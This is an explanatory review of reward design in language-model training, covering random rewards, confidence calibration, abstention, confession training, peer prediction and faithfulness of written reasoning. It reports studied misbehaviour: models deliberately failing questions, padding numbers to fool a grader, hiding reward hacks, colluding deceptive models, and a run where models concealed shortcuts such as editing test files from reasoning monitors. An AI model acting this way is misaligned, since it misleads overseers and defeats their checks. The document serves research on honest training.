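The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. A Llama model reproduced the missing text for 3.8% of them. On a newer test that Qwen was very unlikely to have seen in training, its completion rate fell to zero.

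Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside a Qwen model trained with faulty rewards. They traced the recall of those answers mainly to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or suppress it by adjusting particular neurons there. This is good evidence that recall contributed to the gains on MATH-500. The model still improved slightly on a clean test, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think the model had probably learned to set out its answers better.

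The prompt format also exaggerates the gains. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model scored much worse when they used the standard chat format. Much of its apparent progress in training only recovered the score it could reach without that format. Shao and colleagues found that adding even irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could raise the untrained model's score considerably.

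Memorisation probably explains much of the Qwen result, but it can't explain all of it, because Mao and colleagues found large gains on newly generated problems.

### Does the model's strength explain it?

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models lose less from random rewards. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a question and 8 are right. Correct rewards would give the right answers a combined lead of 4 over the group average. Random rewards give them no lead on average, so the loss is 4. If 14 answers are right, the loss is only 1.75. The loss also varies less from one group of answers to the next, so training should be smoother.

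Some of Chen and colleagues' results fit the argument. On a hard set of training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models gained in the early rounds. But the argument only explains why random rewards harm a strong model less. It doesn't explain why they help, since the average push towards right answers is still zero. A weak model with only 2 right answers out of 16 also loses just 1.75. Chen and colleagues add that less of the loss in strong models comes from rewarding wrong answers, which may matter but doesn't make the average push positive.

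Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of a model's answers is enough to explain how it responds to this training, and found that the model learning from those answers also matters. They took two saved versions of OLMo2, one from the end of its general training on web text and one from early in the more focused stage that followed, called mid-training. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same coin flips, in 16 runs for each combination. With answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. With answers from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7.

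### An ability the model already had

Mao and colleagues think random rewards can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. They trained 37 saved versions of OLMo2 on new arithmetic word problems, with correct rewards in some runs and random ones in others. The table gives average gains for three of these versions.

| Stage of OLMo2 | Accuracy before the run | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards |
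|---|---|---|---|
| Early in general training | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of general training | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

Early in general training, the model could not learn the task even from correct rewards. By the end it could, but random rewards still helped little. Random rewards produced large gains only after mid-training began, and mid-training included material much like the test problems.

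Those gains were very uneven. Of the eight random-reward runs that started from the version at the beginning of mid-training, four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. The average gain for each of the twelve mid-training versions ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was negative for four. Across all 96 runs, the average gain was less than 4 points, and more than half of the models finished with a lower score than they started with. With correct rewards, eleven of the twelve versions reached between 95% and 100% in every run.

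The results also depend on the scoring rule. The model was supposed to put its final number on a separate marked line, but the main scoring rule also accepted a number from elsewhere in the response, using the last one if necessary. Fifteen random-reward runs scored at least 50% under this lenient rule. Under a strict rule that required the marked line, all fifteen scored below 50%, and eleven scored zero.

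Some of the improvement may come from learning to stop after answering. Untrained models often answer a question and then write another one, and the lenient rule can pick up a number from the extra text. When Mao and colleagues cut it off for a version of the newer OLMo 3, the model's score before any reward training rose from 15.5% to 53%. They could not apply this correction to the trained models, so nobody knows how much of the gain it would remove.

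The instruction in the prompt mattered more than the problem. In another set of runs, Mao and colleagues kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the problem with random tokens. One model's score on real problems still rose from about 20% to 68.5%, although the average across 32 runs fell slightly. When they removed the instruction as well, the scores hardly changed. The instruction probably led the model to produce something like mathematical working, which the random updates could strengthen or weaken.

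Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that the range of prompts also matters. Random rewards improved the Qwen model when it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 prompts drawn from ordinary conversations they helped little on one mathematics test and did harm on another. OLMo 3 did worse, declining in mathematics, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions after training on a broad mixture of prompts. Training on only mathematics prompts lowered its score on school arithmetic problems from 86% to about 32%, but changed its scores for general knowledge and following instructions by only 2 or 3 points.

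In the narrow OLMo 3 run, the model also became slightly more certain of its outputs while its arithmetic got much worse. Clay and colleagues infer that narrow training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, which helped Qwen because its existing approach to mathematics was good. They suggest this happens because common answers receive a random reward more often. Common answers also go unrewarded more often, so that can't be the full mechanism, but the strengthening of existing tendencies fits what Shao and colleagues saw with Python.

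### Habits that the reward leaves in place

When the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the model's existing habits largely determine how it behaves. A constant reward doesn't change those habits, and random rewards change them without favouring correct ones. The experiments with random rewards measured accuracy, but Mao and colleagues' proof applies equally to honesty if the answer key is replaced with a record of whether the model reported what it had found. Random rewards don't depend on that record either, so they carry no information about which reports were honest.

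A constant reward won't correct a model that learned in earlier training to say that programs work without testing them. If training also subtracts reward for each token, a model that does test its programs will learn to stop, because testing uses tokens. Random rewards might weaken a dishonest habit in one run and strengthen it in another.

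## Training runs that reward both correct work and honest reporting

An evaluator with an answer key can give a model a reason to work by rewarding only right answers, but this does much less to encourage honesty. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a lucky guess gets the same score as a careful derivation, and "I don't know" gets the same score as a confident mistake. A model with a 10% chance of being right does best by answering, and it gains nothing by mentioning its doubts.

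Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Rewarding only correctness raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But when they asked the trained model how confident it was, its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37, the same as for a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain.

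### A score for stated confidence

In the method that Damani and colleagues propose, called RLCR, the model ends each answer by stating *q*, the probability that the answer is right. Its reward is

*z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term pays for being right, and the second is the quadratic scoring rule, under which an honest *q* earns the most. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states it, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*².

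Damani and colleagues prove that the model can't gain by swapping its best answer for a worse one, since *p*² rises with *p*. This matters because the scoring rule alone would reward deliberate mistakes. Under that rule, a model with a 50% chance of being right expects to lose 0.25 if it reports that chance honestly, but it loses nothing if it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of zero.

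The two terms therefore have to be weighted correctly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, multiply the scoring term by a weight *k* and prove that the reward is safe only if *k* is at most 1. If *k* = 2 and a model has a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.12 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues had tried some unsafe rewards without finding clear cases of models answering wrongly on purpose, but Tan and colleagues found models selectively failing some questions on ordinary datasets.

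RLCR rewards the same improvement in accuracy more on an easy question than on a hard one. Work that raises the chance of being right from *p*₁ to *p*₂ raises the expected reward by (*p*₂ − *p*₁)(*p*₁ + *p*₂). Going from 50% to 90% adds 0.56, compared with 0.40 under a reward for correctness alone. Going from 10% to 30% adds only 0.08, compared with 0.20. If the token penalty for thinking is about 0.2, as in the earlier example, the added reward offsets less than half of it on the harder question.

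*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools such as search engines, describes a related weakness in RLCR. An answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid a penalty for a wrong answer by stating zero confidence. The paper proposes a reward under which every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. An answer with a one in ten chance of being right is then worth at least 0.1 on average, compared with 0.01 under RLCR.

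RLCR did well in the original experiment. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer rated above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
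| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

On six datasets the model had not trained on, its calibration error was 0.21 after RLCR, compared with 0.46 after training for correctness and 0.40 before any training. Some of what the model learned about its own reliability carried over to other subjects, though it judged its reliability much less accurately there than on familiar questions.

A replication by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, was less encouraging. Training the newer Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems reduced its calibration error, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This can happen because a model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which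 answers to trust.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to a habit the model had before this training. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and their confidence was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen statements that the model produces, so if every sampled answer to a hard question comes with "95%", the scoring rule has no lower number to reward. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

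They suggest first showing the model examples with a wide spread of confidence levels. The target confidence for each example is the average of the model's success rate on the question and its score on that attempt, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 70% for the right answers and 20% for the wrong ones. This extra stage improved calibration and separation for five training methods, while accuracy stayed about the same. The first experiment may have gone well without it because a missing paragraph is easier to notice than a slip in a long calculation.

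Even when RLCR works perfectly, it scores only the claim that the final answer is right. A model that found the answer in a leaked file can honestly report 99% confidence without mentioning the file. The method also depends on an accurate answer key. If a rater who approves some wrong answers takes the place of the key, the model earns the most reward by reporting the probability of approval, so training will teach it to report that instead of the probability that the answer is right.

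### Paying for "I don't know"

A simpler method lets the model decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models bluff because most tests and training rewards give no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining earns *a*. A model with a chance *p* of being right expects 2*p* − 1 from answering, so it should answer only if

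*p* > (1 + *a*)/2

If abstaining earns 0, the threshold for answering is 50% confidence. If it earns 0.6, the threshold is 80%, and if it earns 1, the model should answer only when it is certain.

A high threshold protects the user from wrong answers, but rewarding abstention is an awkward way to get one because it also reduces the reward for work. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time if it guesses and 85% of the time if it thinks, with a token penalty of 0.2 for thinking and 0.002 for a short reply.

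| What the model does | Net reward if abstaining earns 0 | Net reward if abstaining earns 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks, then answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guesses | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Abstains at once | −0.002 | 0.598 |

In the second case, the model abstains without trying. If it had done the thinking, its accuracy would have been above the 80% threshold and it would have answered. But thinking is worthwhile in advance only if it would raise accuracy to about 90%, because the expected reward for answering has to make up for both the tokens used and the 0.6 the model would get for abstaining. If abstaining earned nothing, 60% would be enough.

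An evaluator can get the same threshold without rewarding abstention by increasing the penalty for wrong answers. Tan and colleagues show that if abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. The penalty is 4 for a threshold of 80% and 9 for 90%. In the example, a model facing a penalty of 4 would expect 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25 from thinking and answering, minus 0.2 for the tokens, so thinking would still be worthwhile, with a net gain of 0.05.

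Models can also stop trying when using more tokens carries no penalty. *TruthRL* (2025) used GRPO to train models with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of sampled answers, an abstention therefore scores higher than a wrong answer, whereas an ordinary correctness reward gives both 0. During training, abstentions became more common on one set of questions and less common on another, so the models learned more than a general habit of declining.

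*KARL* (2026) found that the same kind of reward can go wrong early in training, when a model seldom gets anything right. In a group of eight attempts with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4, so training pushes the model strongly towards abstaining. Groups that mixed errors and abstentions, with no right answers, dominated what the model learned about abstaining. Once the model abstains every time, all eight rewards are equal and the reward no longer changes the model, even if it could have learned the answer. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap".

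The most extreme test so far gave the same reward for abstaining as for a right answer. In theory, this removes any reason to work, because the model can get the full reward by always abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tried it with Qwen3-8B, and the model did not learn to always abstain. It abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

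According to the paper, the smallest change in behaviour that earns the full reward is to keep right answers and replace doubtful ones with "I don't know". A model that already answers a question correctly earns the full reward there, so it has no incentive to switch to "I don't know". But it also has no incentive to learn the answers it doesn't know. If the trainer also penalised the model for each token, "I don't know" would earn more than a correct answer on every question because it is shorter.

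With any of these rewards, a model can say it doesn't know an answer that it knows or could have worked out. An evaluator can check for this by asking the same questions again without letting the model abstain. If the model then gets most of them right, it had abstained on questions it could answer.

Users also differ in how much risk they accept, but fixed rewards impose the same threshold on everyone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore proposes stating the threshold in the prompt. Training models to follow it has been hard. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the developers of an earlier method reported that their model behaved much the same whatever threshold they asked for. The 2026 paper reports that its new method does teach a model to adapt to the threshold.

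A stated confidence also solves this problem, since users can apply their own thresholds to it. Tan and colleagues show that the two kinds of reward are closely related. Suppose that after the model states its confidence, the evaluator draws a threshold *t* at random with density 2(1 − *t*), which makes low thresholds more likely. If the confidence is above *t*, the answer earns 1 if correct and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) if wrong. Otherwise, it counts as an abstention and earns 0. The average reward over all thresholds equals the RLCR reward.

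### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports an attempt to have a model describe how it did the work, which neither a confidence score nor an abstention does. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

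In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the numbers 12 and 18 after its sentences, which might have fooled a careless grader, but the sentences were not the right lengths. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, not just of violations, so if the model had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

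The arrangement resembles employing a separate diagnostician, because making the main answer look good does not raise the confession's reward. Unlike a flat fee, though, that reward is higher when the judge considers the confession complete and accurate.

Here, the same network also acts as both experts, writing the answer and the confession. Bester and Dahm had to rule out private deals between the diagnostician and the expert who provides the treatment, and a model that has learned to fool the judge of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. OpenAI tested this by training both outputs against a weak judge that the model could exploit. The model's main answers got worse while the judge rated them better, but its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations.

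OpenAI thinks this happens because telling the truth, with evidence, is easier than inventing a consistent story that will pass the judge. The method depends on honesty being easier, because the judge has no record of what the model did. That assumption is plausible for a miscounted sentence but less obviously true of a long research task, where the judge may be unable to follow the evidence. OpenAI's experiments were also small.

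Rewarding honest confessions does not encourage a model to work on the task. Suppose a correct program and one that only fools the tests each receive a reward of 1, and an honest report of what the model did adds another 1. A model that cheats and admits it receives 2, the same as a model that did the work, and uses fewer tokens. As with equal markups, it has no reason to lie about its work or to do it properly. If the trainer responded by cancelling the task reward whenever the model admitted a shortcut, the model would gain 1 and lose 1 by admitting it, so it would no longer have a reason to be honest.

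An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) taught a model to say when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer, then trained it with rewards for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. Only 6% of its responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88% for a model without the first stage. But the first model mentioned the influence of hints 94% of the time and the second only 10%, which suggests that both followed hints in nearly every response and that the first stage made the cheating visible without reducing it.

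### Comparing models with one another

Sometimes there is no answer key and nobody can judge the work. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, then compare models with one another, using a form of peer prediction. A small language model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely it is that a second model will give a particular answer. It then reads the first model's answer and estimates again. The first model's score is

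log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

The score is about 1.39 if reading the first model's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, and about −0.69 if it lowers the estimate to 5%. An answer that doesn't change the estimate scores zero, so a model gains nothing by being vague. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward.

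They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B. First they trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores over those with low ones, using 120,000 pairs and no answer key. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained. Training restored less accuracy when a model with 7 billion parameters rated the answers directly instead.

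A larger expert makes the scores worse. Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the scores of individual answers correlated with whether those answers were right:

| Parameters of the scoring model | Peer comparison | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer has to rely on the witnesses, so a misleading witness makes her predictions much worse and gets a low score. She hardly needs witnesses if she can work it out herself. That would explain why the scores carry less information when the expert is strong, but not why the correlation turns negative. An evaluator would want to first test the choice of expert on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

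The correlations are low even in the best case, though Qiu and colleagues point out that a continuous score can't correlate very strongly with a right-or-wrong outcome. When they averaged over whole subjects, the correlation between peer scores and accuracy rose to 0.80 across subjects within mathematics, but it was −0.56 for general knowledge. Mathematics may suit the method because one correct derivation helps to predict another, while in general knowledge several models can share the same misconception.

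Rewarding agreement has a familiar weakness, which is that models can agree because they share a misconception. Models trained on much the same text have many shortcuts in common, like the graders who judged essays by length. Models could also collude. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

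It is still unclear whether peer scores would make a model work harder. The training experiment started from a model that could answer correctly before it was trained to deceive, so it only had to go back to giving those answers. None of these experiments penalized the models for effort.

### Paying for visible effort

An evaluator who can't check the answer may still be able to see the model's written reasoning, and could reward the model for writing more of it. A bonus of 0.0002 per token would cancel the per-token penalty in the earlier example. But the model would earn the same bonus for a thousand tokens restating the question as for a thousand tokens of calculation.

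Models write reasoning that makes little difference to their answers even when they aren't rewarded for length. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for correct answers only. To test whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at each point and made the model answer immediately. If the model is as likely to give its final answer after the first few words as after the whole text, the rest of the reasoning did not affect the answer.

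By this measure, the reasoning became less important during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it had almost no effect by the end. Where the reasoning had little effect and was too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. In these cases the model's answer is in effect fixed before it starts to write, and the reasoning only looks like work. Reasoning became reliably more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, probably because those tasks couldn't be solved without it.

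Yu and colleagues also found that tasks on which reasoning grew longer tended to be those on which it became more important. Length is therefore a fair sign of work as long as nobody pays for it. A bonus for length would probably spoil the sign, since padding is the quickest way to collect it. (Their experiments didn't include such a bonus, so this is an inference.)

Researchers added one reward for reasoning that changes the model's answer, and another for reasoning from which a second model can work out the answer without seeing the question. Both properties improved, and accuracy stayed at the level of ordinary training. This approach comes closer to rewarding an explanation of how the model reached its answer than rewarding length does. It still doesn't ensure that the reasoning is complete, because the second model only has to arrive at the same answer and can fill in missing steps itself.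 A model could also leave out an improper step, such as looking up the expected output of a test, and write a sound derivation in its place.

That becomes more likely if the trainer punishes what the reasoning reveals. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run, not part of any product, in which training had put direct pressure on the reasoning. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.

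The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common, yet an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

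In OpenAI's experiment, admitting a shortcut raised the reward for the confession and did not change the reward for the task. In Google's run, mentioning a shortcut apparently lowered the reward. The model could avoid this by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it in its reasoning, and the second was evidently easier to learn.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety report by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. Google does use the monitors' findings to fix its training environments. For example, if a model's reasoning shows that it passed a test by editing the test file, engineers can lock the file. The shortcut then no longer earns reward, and the model isn't penalized for having mentioned it.
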